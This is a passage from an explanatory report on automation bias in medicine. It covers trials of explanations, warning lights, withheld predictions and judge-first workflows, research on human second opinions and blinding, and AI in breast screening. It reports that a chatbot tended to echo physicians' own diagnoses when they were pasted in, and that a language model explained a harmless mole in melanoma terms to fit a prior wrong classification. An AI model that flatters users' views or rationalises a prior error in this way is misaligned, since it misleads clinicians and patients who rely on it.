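When the AI was right, its answer with a written explanation raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the answer alone. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and by 14.6 without it. Participants who read an explanation followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Poor explanations also persuaded them. In one case, the language model described an unusual but harmless mole in terms that fitted melanoma because the AI system had already classified it as melanoma.

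The written explanation still helped on average, because the AI was right five times out of six. On these figures, an explanation would help more than the answer alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A health service might therefore reasonably choose to provide explanations, even though they would make the AI's errors harder for patients to notice. If the software is wrong about the knee patient, a fluent explanation could lead her to forgo the second opinion she needs.

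The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, which was to type up to three diagnoses for each photograph in a set covering more than 30 skin conditions. Working alone, they put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised that by about 21 percentage points, and wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it.

The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong AI advice could hardly have lowered their scores. This makes the scores weak evidence for Columbia DBMI's claim that expertise acts as a firewall against such advice. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students, who did the same task and deferred to the AI more often than the physicians did.

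MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that clinicians did best with a bare prediction. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 with a written explanation, but Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) rightly notes that this gap is not statistically significant. Written explanations had one clear benefit for the physicians, whose confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. That is encouraging because, in the experiment with pathologists, those who felt surer with the AI also relied on it more.

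### Warning the clinician

A warning shows clinicians which answers to check more closely, so they don't have to be equally suspicious of all of them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one on 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the group's earlier trial of planted errors in a chatbot's recommendations. These physicians had also trained in using language models, for at least 10 hours according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*.

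Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians, the control group, saw only the recommendations. The other half also learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and saw a red, orange or green light and an accuracy rating beside each recommendation. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

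The light was based on the average of ratings from three language models of different families. It is therefore a kind of AI second opinion, given to the doctor instead of the patient. Like the AI second opinions that Ploug and Holm hoped for, it is cheap and fast, and the doctor does not have to suspect a problem to receive it.

Like an AI second opinion, the light can also fail when different models make the same mistake. The trial was an easy test of this because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, and three capable models will often recognise an error that no model would have made. The other models are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes unprompted, and they might then give it a green light. A doctor who sees a green light beside a wrong answer could well be worse off than one who sees no light.

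The two parts of the warning were presented together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The light probably had the larger effect, because a high test score encourages doctors to trust the chatbot in general and does not help them find the three bad recommendations.

### Withholding doubtful answers

Software could also withhold its recommendation when it is likely to be wrong. Computer scientists have usually estimated the benefits of this approach, called selective prediction, by assuming that clinicians who get no recommendation will decide as they would have without AI.

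*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The study again used cases of acute respiratory failure, but this time asked clinicians for treatments as well as diagnoses. A patient could need antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, steroids for COPD, or any combination of these.

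Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For 125 clinicians, the AI showed its prediction for all three conditions. For the other 134, it withheld the wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that they understood the message to mean that the model might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that they should decide for themselves.

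The table covers only the decisions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing the predictions had lowered accuracy by 12 points, and withholding them recovered 5. Withholding them removed almost all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra undertreatment, which is a poor result for a patient with pneumonia who goes without antibiotics. The remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55% against 62%, could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. The clinicians' diagnoses, the preregistered main outcome, followed a similar pattern.

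Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this, or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention. A doctor who reads that heart failure is likely may treat the heart failure and think less about COPD. Either way, the result resembles an omission error.

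Experience with decision support software may help. Among clinicians who had used it at work, the rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher with AI than without it, compared with 13 points higher among those who had not. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and the study was too small to compare the two groups reliably.

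The experiment also gave the software an advantage it could not have in a clinic, because the researchers used the known correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and, to make the selection less perfect, a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of those hidden. In a clinic, the software would have to estimate when it was likely to be wrong, and it would still show the mistakes it was most confident about.

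### Judging the case before seeing the answer

A clinic could withhold every AI answer, right or wrong, until clinicians have recorded their own, so that the withholding doesn't signal whether the AI is correct. This should help because a surgeon who has already written "try physiotherapy first" formed that view without being anchored by the software. If the software then recommends surgery, the disagreement is visible, and the surgeon has to decide what would justify a change of mind.

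Recording a judgement could also make doctors stubborn. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software's suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. If the software is usually right, a safeguard that makes doctors ignore it would harm patients.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians a custom version of GPT-4 that analysed a case, compared its conclusions with the physician's and criticised both. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, using the usual reference sources, and could revise after seeing the AI's analysis.

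The physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The 3-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the test that matter most to a patient, and this difference was statistically significant.

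The trial was not designed to test resistance to bad advice, though its results appear to count against having physicians judge a case before seeing the AI's analysis. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so a physician could do very well by agreeing with it. Those conditions favor any arrangement that encourages agreement. Physicians who answered first still revised their answers after seeing the AI's analysis, improving their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and making them worse in 12.

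In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case, and the chatbot tended to agree with them. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it analyzed the case without them. Judging first therefore keeps both assessments independent only if the software doesn't receive the clinician's answer.

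Xu and colleagues compared showing the AI's answer after a person's first decision with showing it before, and included wrong advice. All participants made two decisions about each photograph. Some decided alone and then again with the AI's answer, while others decided with the answer and then reconsidered after it had disappeared from the screen. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for both lay people and physicians.

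The order may still have affected how people handled the AI's mistakes. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they gave no correct answers when the AI was wrong. Among lay people, seeing the AI first raised the deferential share by about 8 percentage points, although this could be chance. The largest rise among physicians was 19 percentage points, in the group that received written explanations. Xu and colleagues consider this clear evidence for letting clinicians judge first.

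"Clear" is too strong, because most physicians saw only two or three photographs with wrong advice. Even without AI, a physician who is right 11.5% of the time would miss two such cases in a row about 78% of the time, and would be counted as deferential just for not recognising the rash. This affects both orders equally, so it does not explain the 19-point difference between them, but it makes the measure poor at distinguishing deference from ignorance.

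In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 American physicians proposed a plan for a patient with chest pain and then used an AI system. None of them used the AI before proposing a plan, so the trial could not show whether the order matters.

Judging first also creates a record, which is useful even if it doesn't make the surgeon more accurate. If the knee patient's notes contain a dated entry recommending surgery from before the surgeon opened the software, the surgeon's agreement with the software is real evidence. If the entry recommends physiotherapy and the final plan is surgery, the patient can ask what changed. Xu and colleagues suggest that a system could use such a record to request another human opinion automatically whenever the AI's answer substantially alters a clinician's first assessment.

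### What the safeguards leave uncorrected

The traffic light has the most promising result, but much of the harm from automation bias probably remains. In the earlier trial, physicians lost about 14 points to the planted errors. If the control group in the traffic light trial lost as much, the light and the test score together recovered a little over half of the loss. This comparison is rough because the trials involved different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT, and the true gain could be as small as 1.4 points.

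In the selective prediction experiment, clinicians working without AI made the wrong treatment decision 38% of the time on the conditions the software also tended to get wrong. Even a perfect safeguard against automation bias would only return clinicians to that error rate. An outside adviser might also catch some of these errors, unless the adviser finds the same cases difficult for the same reasons.

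Like the experiments on wrong advice, these used prepared cases instead of patients in a clinic. They included between 35 clinicians (the neurosurgeons) and 457 (Jabbour's first experiment), which is respectable for research of this kind. But each clinician had few mistakes to catch, with three in the nudge trial and at most seven for Spitzer's radiologists. Explanations have been studied more than the other safeguards here, but the evidence on them is still mostly weak. The review that describes the neurosurgeons rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

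## What second opinions from clinicians change, and whether they are independent

An outside adviser can examine the knee patient, order another scan and tell her that her surgeon is wrong. Researchers have studied such second opinions for decades, though mostly where the first opinion came from a doctor rather than software. Their results give a rough idea of how often an adviser would disagree with her surgeon, and suggest that many advisers are swayed by the opinion they are supposed to check.

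### How often a second opinion changes the diagnosis or treatment

*Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* (Weyerstraß, Prediger and colleagues, 2020) traces second opinions to the early 1970s, when some American insurers began to require them before certain operations because surgery rates were excessive and varied between regions. *Analysis of second opinion programs* reports that many studies of programmes for planned surgery date from the 1970s and 1980s, and that most come from the United States. The early programmes came into question in the 1990s, according to *The Value of a Second Opinion for Breast Cancer Patients* (Garcia, Spruill and colleagues, 2018), because nobody had a definitive way to tell which recommendation was right. Later research also lacks a definitive way to tell.

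*Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reports an estimate that up to two-thirds of second opinions change the diagnosis or treatment. It cites a 2014 systematic review of second opinions sought by patients, by Payne, Singh and colleagues, and two later reviews. Jahanzeb's paper covers 60 publications on cancer patients, including a 2016 systematic review that found changes in 12% to 69% of cases.

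Part of this spread arises because researchers count different things, as five of the studies in Jahanzeb's review illustrate.

| Patients | What counted as a change | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 591 with breast cancer, Netherlands | A major discrepancy, mainly in the primary treatment, first operation or reconstruction | 29.1% |
| 188 with lung cancer, Netherlands | A different diagnosis | 9% |
| | A different treatment recommendation | 37% |
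| 120 with various cancers, United States | A clinically meaningful change in treatment | 35% |
| 1,970 breast pathology reviews, United States | A discrepancy affecting care | 11.5% |
| 588 cancer and blood patients in a national programme, United States | A changed diagnosis | 5.1% |
| | A changed treatment | 27.0% |

Advisers changed the treatment much more often than the diagnosis in both studies that report the two separately. Similarly, two surgeons would probably agree that the knee patient has arthritis, but they may well disagree about whether to operate now.

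Garcia and colleagues studied 70 patients who came to a cancer centre in South Carolina after another hospital had diagnosed them with breast cancer. Specialists at the centre reviewed each patient's scans and tissue samples and discussed the case at a weekly meeting. The diagnosis changed for 30 patients (43%). For 14 of them, the pathologists read the tissue sample differently. In the other 16, the centre found further cancer through additional biopsies.

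More than half of the changes therefore depended on new tests, which a second AI system working only from the first hospital's records could not have replaced.

The 43% is high for this kind of study. Garcia and colleagues cite similar studies in which 0% to 13% of diagnoses changed, and they suggest that their centre found more changes because it serves many rural areas with few specialists. Only 6 of the 70 patients had received their first opinion at an academic medical centre. The researchers did not check whether the new diagnoses led to different treatment.

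Weinfurtner, Mallory and Bermudez (2022) report in *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection* that specialists at a cancer centre in Florida reread the breast ultrasounds of 400 consecutive patients and disagreed with the original report in 108 cases (27%). These second opinions changed the care of only 47 patients (12%). Of these, 10 had cancer that the first hospital had not found, 10 avoided a biopsy, and 22 avoided follow-up of harmless findings.

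Repeat ultrasounds led to 27 new recommendations for a biopsy, 9 of which led to a cancer diagnosis. Most of the other patients presumably had a needle put into healthy or harmless tissue, a drawback of the rereading that many would accept for the chance of finding a cancer early.

Weyerstraß and colleagues report the figures closest to the knee patient's situation. They examined 1,414 orthopaedic patients who had used Medexo between 2011 and 2016. Medexo is a German company that sells second opinions outside the country's statutory scheme. Its specialists did not confirm the first recommendation in 65% of the cases with data, and the share was 74% for knee problems.

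Weyerstraß and colleagues counted any change of treatment category, which would include a change from physiotherapy to surgery as well as the reverse. The 74% figure is therefore not the knee patient's chance of being offered an unnecessary operation. The specialists worked from records and scans and never met the patients. In earlier studies that Weyerstraß and colleagues cite, advisers agreed with the first recommendation for knee problems in 59% to 86% of cases, compared with 26% at Medexo.

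### Why these figures do not carry over to AI

People who seek a second opinion often have a reason to doubt the first. In a French cohort of 1,552 patients that Jahanzeb includes, the odds that the two opinions differed were almost three times as high in complex cases as in other cases. If health services offered a second opinion to everyone who received an AI recommendation, many of the cases would be simple, and advisers would probably disagree less often.

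Doctors may be better than patients at picking the cases that need another look. Jahanzeb describes an American study of 684 men with prostate biopsies in which second opinions changed the diagnosis in 41.4% of cases when the urologist had requested them and in 25.0% when the patient had. AI could weaken this advantage, because doctors who feel sure have less reason to ask a colleague, and pathologists in one experiment were more confident when they had an AI system's estimate.

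A second opinion can also make a treatment plan worse. In a survey of 238 American men with early prostate cancer and their urologists, surgery was included in 71% of recommendations at the first opinion and 91% at the second, with an increase even among men at low risk. Many men with low-risk prostate cancer can safely be monitored instead, so some second opinions may have encouraged unnecessary surgery.

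Researchers sometimes use treatment guidelines to judge which opinion was better, which gives better evidence than counting disagreements. In a German study of 164 patients with breast or gynaecological cancer, 34.8% of the first recommendations did not follow the guidelines, and the second opinion improved care in 56.7% of cases. But guidelines help less when there are two reasonable treatments and the choice depends on what the patient wants, as it often does with a painful knee.

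The most direct test of a second opinion would be how patients fare afterwards, but few researchers have studied this. Weinfurtner and colleagues followed some patients for three years. Among those who stayed at the centre, no cancer appeared at suspicious spots that specialists had judged harmless. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show that the rereading improved patients' outcomes overall.

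Of the patients Weyerstraß and colleagues surveyed, about 60% had followed the second opinion, and they were no more satisfied with the results of their treatment than those who had chosen something else. This is a reason not to treat a 65% disagreement rate as a 65% error rate. It does not prove that the advice made no difference, because patients were not randomly assigned to treatments and many did not answer. *Effects of a medical second opinion programme on patients' decision* (Weigl, Pietzner and colleagues, 2021), a study of people advised to have a knee replacement, described the effects of second opinions before planned surgery as largely unknown.

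### What happened in Germany's statutory scheme

Germany has evaluated how a legal right to a second opinion works in ordinary clinics. The G-BA, the joint committee that runs the scheme, commissioned the evaluation in 2021 and released the results with its *Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Freigabe des Abschlussberichts* (2024). The evaluators surveyed patients and doctors and analysed insurance data on hysterectomies and tonsil operations, the first procedures to qualify.

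Doctors told patients about the right, but not everywhere and not in the way the rules prescribe. Regional differences in how often surgeons performed the operations did not shrink, although such differences were one reason for choosing tonsil operations. The evaluators concluded that care had not changed since the scheme began. Patients could not easily find the information they needed, and both specialties had too few authorised advisers.

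The evaluators also found no sign of three of the feared side effects: later operations, patients seeking third opinions, and patients moving their treatment to the adviser's hospital.

May, Könsgen and colleagues (2023), in *Does the second opinion directive in Germany reach the patient?*, looked more closely at what patients heard by surveying 102 people to whom a doctor had recommended a qualifying operation.

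| What the doctor told the patient | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| That they could seek a second opinion | 73.5% |
| That a patient leaflet existed | 48.0% |
| That they could take their medical records with them | 43.1% |
| That the adviser could not perform the operation | 41.2% |
| Where to find an adviser | 31.4% |

The true shares are probably lower, because the doctors handed out the questionnaires and so knew that researchers were interested in the subject. May and colleagues also interviewed 26 patients. One learned of the right the day before surgery, and another at a check-up afterwards. A third patient had the impression that the doctor found having to mention the right idiotic. Half obtained a second opinion, all of them informally rather than through the statutory scheme.

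The gynaecologists and ear, nose and throat specialists in *Physicians’ Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* supported second opinions in principle but tended to consider the directive unnecessary. They objected to the extra work and the shortage of authorised advisers.

These results are better evidence about how the scheme was delivered than about the effects of second opinions. A scheme that few patients use cannot change national surgery rates much, however good its advisers are. The pandemic also disrupted clinics during the evaluation, and the evaluators could not be sure that patients who reported a second opinion had obtained it under the scheme.

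The evaluation did not cover knee replacement, which was added to the list later. The evaluators wanted it studied before the G-BA changed the rules, because knee patients differ from tonsil patients in age, urgency and what they need to know. G-BA (2025) nevertheless used findings from the evaluation when it amended the directive in August 2025. G-BA's *Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Veröffentlichung eines Patientenmerkblattes* (2026) followed with a patient leaflet in January 2026.

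### Who gets a second opinion, and what it costs them

Between 6.5% and 42% of cancer patients seek a second opinion, depending on the study. In Germany, 24% of the general population has had at least one, according to a survey cited in *Attitude toward second opinions in Germany*.

Jahanzeb finds that cancer patients who seek second opinions tend to be younger, female, better educated, better off and insured, although not every study found this. In an Australian study, insured patients had twice the odds of seeking one. Some American studies found lower rates among Black patients than white patients, and Spanish-speaking Latina women with an early form of breast cancer obtained second opinions less often than white women or English-speaking Latina women. These findings support Yu's warning that rights may do least for the patients who need them most.

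Many more patients want a second opinion than get one. In Japan, 79% of patients at general hospitals said they would be willing to seek one for cancer, but only 1.6% of more than 2.6 million cancer patients did. Jahanzeb suggests fees and deference to doctors as possible reasons. In an older German survey, 94% of patients wanted a second opinion, but 20% knew they could have one. Other patients don't seek one because they are in shock after the diagnosis, feel short of time, or fear damaging their relationship with the doctor.

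Delay depends on how the adviser works. Medexo's patients waited about five days on average, though the company recorded the wait for only 251 of them. A specialist who must see the patient in person will usually take longer. Among American women who sought second opinions about breast cancer, those who had low incomes or were African American or Latin American waited longer for treatment. The G-BA excluded cancer from Germany's statutory scheme partly because it considered the ten-day minimum wait unreasonable for cancer patients. The knee patient has already waited two years, so ten days would matter much less to her.

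Jahanzeb found few studies of whether second opinions are cost-effective. Garcia and colleagues mention a review of 535 prostate cancer cases in which a second reading of the tissue samples changed only 1.3% of diagnoses, about 7 men, but saved thousands of dollars by preventing needless operations. Rereading a tissue sample costs less than a new consultation, so a second opinion on a knee problem might not save money.

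### Whether advisers judge for themselves

A disagreement shows that the adviser did not simply copy the first opinion. Agreement is harder to interpret, because an adviser who knows the first diagnosis may have relied on it to reach the same one.

*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial that tested this. The 149 participants were dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples. Each read 18 samples, ranging from harmless moles to invasive melanoma, and assigned each to one of five classes of severity. At least a year later, they read the same samples again. According to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*, nobody told them the samples were the same.

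In the later round, participants saw another dermatopathologist's diagnosis for a random selection of the samples. These diagnoses were real, but the researchers always chose one that was either more or less severe than the participant's own earlier diagnosis. For the remaining samples, the researchers told participants that no previous diagnosis was available.

The comparison with those remaining samples matters because pathologists sometimes change their minds on their own. Across 5,322 readings, participants were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe diagnosis when they had seen a more severe one (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). They were 1.38 times as likely to move to a less severe diagnosis after seeing a less severe one (1.19 to 1.59). For example, if 20 in 100 diagnoses would have become more severe anyway, a relative risk of 1.52 means that about 30 would after a more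 severe opinion.

A similar trend appeared among dermatopathologists who had said beforehand that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. The knee patient therefore can't rely on an adviser's own view of whether the surgeon's letter will influence the advice.

Surgeons also seem to be influenced by the first recommendation. In an experiment that Weyerstraß and colleagues cite, orthopaedic surgeons recommended an intervention more often when they knew the first doctor had recommended one. Oncologists are less confident of their independence than some of Elmore's participants were. In another study, about two-thirds of 65 oncologists thought it likely that knowing the first recommendation influences the second opinion.

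Elmore and colleagues also found that earlier diagnoses led participants away from correct answers. According to UCLA Health, Elmore concluded that someone giving a second opinion should not see the first if the second is meant to be independent.

### Blinded readers in English breast screening

Breast screening provides evidence from everyday care. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, another reader or a group arbitrates. Some centres, but not all, hide the first reader's decision from the second.

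*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded second reading using the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. The second reader was blinded for about a third of the women.

| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Readers disagreed, among women the first reader wanted to recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
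| Women recalled after any arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Women in whom screening found cancer | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Recalled women who had cancer (positive predictive value) | 22.1% | 20.6% |

Second readers who could see that the first reader had decided to recall a woman for more tests were more likely to agree. When they agreed, the case usually did not go to arbitration, where the recall might have been overturned. When second readers could not see the first decision, centres recalled about 22 fewer women without cancer per 10,000 screened. The difference in cancers found was small enough to be due to chance.

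When the first reader had seen nothing suspicious, second readers wanted to recall almost the same share of women on a first screen, about 2.3%, whether or not they were blinded to the first reader's decision. Seeing that decision therefore mostly pushed second readers towards more testing, although a reader who sees "no recall" for 95 of every 100 women may learn to pay little attention to it.

Cooper and colleagues did not randomly assign readers to blinded or unblinded second reading, and centres that blind their readers may differ in other ways. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%). Since first readers had no earlier decision to copy, this suggests that the centres do differ. Recall was still lower with blinding at the six centres that used both practices, which makes the finding more believable, but some of the benefit in the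 table probably comes from other differences between centres.

The effect of blinding also depends on what happens when readers disagree. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which every woman was recalled for further tests if either reader was concerned. Screening caught 83% of cancers with blinded readers and 76% without blinding, but blinded readers also recalled more healthy women. In England, such disagreements went to arbitration first. A patient who gets two conflicting opinions about her knee has nobody to arbitrate unless someone arranges it.

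### Whether blinding makes the diagnosis more accurate

The best comparison of blinded and unblinded second opinions found almost no difference in accuracy, although blinded ones should be more accurate if advisers copy some of the first doctor's mistakes. In *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, 74 dermatopathologists read 100 skin samples, and 151 then gave further opinions after seeing the earlier diagnoses. Single readers agreed with an expert consensus 65.3% of the time. A blinded second opinion raised this to 69.2% and an unblinded one to 69.9%.

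This is compatible with Elmore's trial. When two equally skilled pathologists disagree, each is right about as often as the other. A pathologist giving a second opinion who moves towards the first diagnosis will therefore lose some correct answers and gain about as many. The first diagnosis can strongly influence the second in both directions without changing average accuracy.

The same is true of the doctor in the earlier example who copies the software half the time. Copying leaves the doctor's error rate unchanged but makes more of the errors coincide with the software's. A health service that measured only the doctor's accuracy would miss the harm to patients, who would more often hear the same mistake twice and take it for confirmation.

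With the skin samples too, advisers who knew the first diagnosis agreed with it more often, and they tended to be more confident when they agreed, even if the diagnosis was wrong. The researchers propose that the adviser first make a diagnosis without seeing the earlier one, and that the two pathologists then discuss the case if they differ. This would keep the evidence from separate judgements and still let each pathologist point out what the other had missed.

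Even fully separate second opinions can leave most errors uncorrected. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) used 187 pathologists' separate readings of 240 skin samples to simulate second opinions, adding a third where the first two differed. The share of wrong diagnoses fell only from 47.9% to 44.8%.

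The pathologists had not seen one another's answers, but they made many of the same mistakes. Combining opinions cut the share of diagnoses that were too severe from 6.3% to 3.1%. The share that were too mild stayed at about 42%, because most errors went in that direction and the next pathologist often repeated them. The researchers had deliberately included many difficult samples, so the error rates are far higher than a patient with an ordinary mole should expect.

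The adviser's training mattered more. For thin invasive melanomas, general pathologists working alone were wrong 66% of the time and dermatopathologists 44%. Diagnoses were most accurate when every reader was a dermatopathologist. On this evidence, the knee patient would gain more from an adviser who specialises in knees than from one who has not seen her surgeon's letter, though she can reasonably ask for both.

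### What advisers leave out

A clinician giving a second opinion can form an independent judgement but not tell the patient all of it. Jahanzeb describes a study of second opinions based on interviews with 26 Dutch oncologists and haematologists. The doctors avoided mentioning minor disagreements with the first doctor, to protect their relationship with the colleague who had referred the patient.

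Some of this is sensible. A patient with cancer may not benefit from hearing that one oncologist would schedule a scan two weeks earlier than another. But the adviser decides which differences are minor. An adviser who would have tried another three months of physiotherapy instead of operating now might call that a small difference, while the knee patient might consider it the most important thing the adviser could tell her.

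Blinding cannot prevent this kind of omission, because it happens after the adviser has made up their mind. Some rules in Germany's scheme might help. The adviser must explain the alternatives and, if the patient asks, disclose financial ties and provide a written report. The first doctor learns the result only if the patient wishes. Advice is also harder to soften in writing than in conversation, although nobody appears to have tested whether German advisers are franker than Dutch ones.

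Patients may not notice when a second opinion isn't independent. Between 79% and 94% of cancer patients in Australian and German studies called their second opinion helpful and reassuring. In a Dutch study of 70 patients, two-thirds of those with advanced cancer expected a different result, but most found that the second opinion largely or completely matched the first. The agreement reduced their uncertainty, and would have done so whether or not the adviser had worked independently.

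### When the first opinion came from software

None of the advisers in these studies was checking an AI recommendation, so applying the findings to AI requires inference. An adviser who has seen the software's answer may be anchored by it, as the dermatopathologists were by their colleagues' diagnoses. The experiments in which doctors followed wrong AI advice make this more plausible, but they do not show how strong the effect would be in a second opinion. It might be weaker for an adviser asked to look for mistakes than for a doctor using the software to save time, but stronger if the adviser works with the same product every day.

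The similar accuracy of blinded and unblinded opinions may not hold for AI recommendations either, because it depends on the two assessors being about equally accurate. If the software is much more accurate than the adviser, an adviser who never sees its answer will sometimes reject a correct recommendation. If it is much less accurate, seeing its answer will do more harm than good. When nobody knows which is more accurate, it is reasonable for the adviser to judge first and compare afterwards, provided they do not simply defer to the software when the two disagree.

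It is also harder to blind a clinician giving a second opinion on a knee than one reviewing a tissue sample. A laboratory can send a pathologist a slide with no diagnosis attached. A knee patient will probably say why she has come, and advisers in Germany's scheme know the recommendation from the start because their task is to confirm or reject a recommended operation. A company that works from records, as Medexo does, could remove the software's and the surgeon's recommendations before passing on the file, but its specialist would not examine the knee. An adviser who sees the patient in person could stay partly blinded by examining her and reading the X-rays before opening the letter, and by asking her to describe her pain before she describes the plan.

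## AI devices in everyday care: what has been observed

Some of the largest studies of AI in everyday care come from breast screening, where English researchers also compared blinded and unblinded readers. Nobody planted errors in these studies, and the radiologists were responsible for real women. Screening looks for disease and does not determine how to treat it, so the results apply only indirectly to the knee patient, but they show what can happen when software takes over part of a second reader's work.

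### Breast screening with AI

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations had only one reader. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

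In a mammography screening trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and Sánchez reports that their reading workload fell by 44.2%. Finding more cancers is less useful if screening misses others, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of 1.18 is just below the 20% increase the researchers had set out to rule out.

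Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear.

The gain in sensitivity looks larger than the benefit the trial has shown so far. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case she was treated needlessly. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

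The MASAI trial counts against the idea that an independent second reader is always worth having. Most women in the AI group had one radiologist, assisted by the software, instead of two, yet screening did not get worse. The software was accurate enough to assign two radiologists to the examinations where a second one was most useful. Radiologists may still have followed some of the software's mistakes. The trial compared totals, so it could not show this harm if correct advice more than made up for it. When the software gave a woman's cancer a low score, she had one radiologist to notice it instead of two.

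*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on Germany's PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read each woman's mammograms. They could choose whether to use the AI viewer, and at least one of them did so for 260,739 women. If either radiologist found a mammogram suspicious, a group of radiologists discussed the case before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests.

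| Study | Who read the mammograms in the AI group | Cancers found per 1,000 women with AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | One radiologist for about 90% of examinations, two for the rest | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| PRAIM, Germany | Two radiologists, at least one using AI | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | One radiologist, as in standard practice there | 5.7 | 5.0 |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the review that reports the Korean figures, advises against pooling trials like these because they addressed different questions.

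The recall rate in PRAIM was similar in both groups, at 37.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 38.3 without. Screening with AI detected 1.0 more cancers per 1,000 women, but 0.6 of these were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive. The increase in invasive cancers detected, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

PRAIM was also not randomised, and the radiologists' reading habits could have biased the comparison. Some used the AI viewer to read examinations that the software had tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues replaced their planned analysis with one that gave more weight to comparable examinations, and the result held up under several checks. Some of the researchers were affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the software. MASAI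 provides stronger evidence that AI helps, but PRAIM shows more clearly how radiologists responded to it.

Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to using AI as an independent second opinion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and that a high AI score could send it to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist was concerned. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. AI alone found about as many cancers as the two radiologists.

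This is good evidence for Ploug and Holm's suggestion that another AI system could sometimes give the second opinion. But it applies to a narrow task in which the readers needed only the images, and in ScreenTrustCAD, humans still discussed the suspicious cases.

### What radiologists did when the software disagreed

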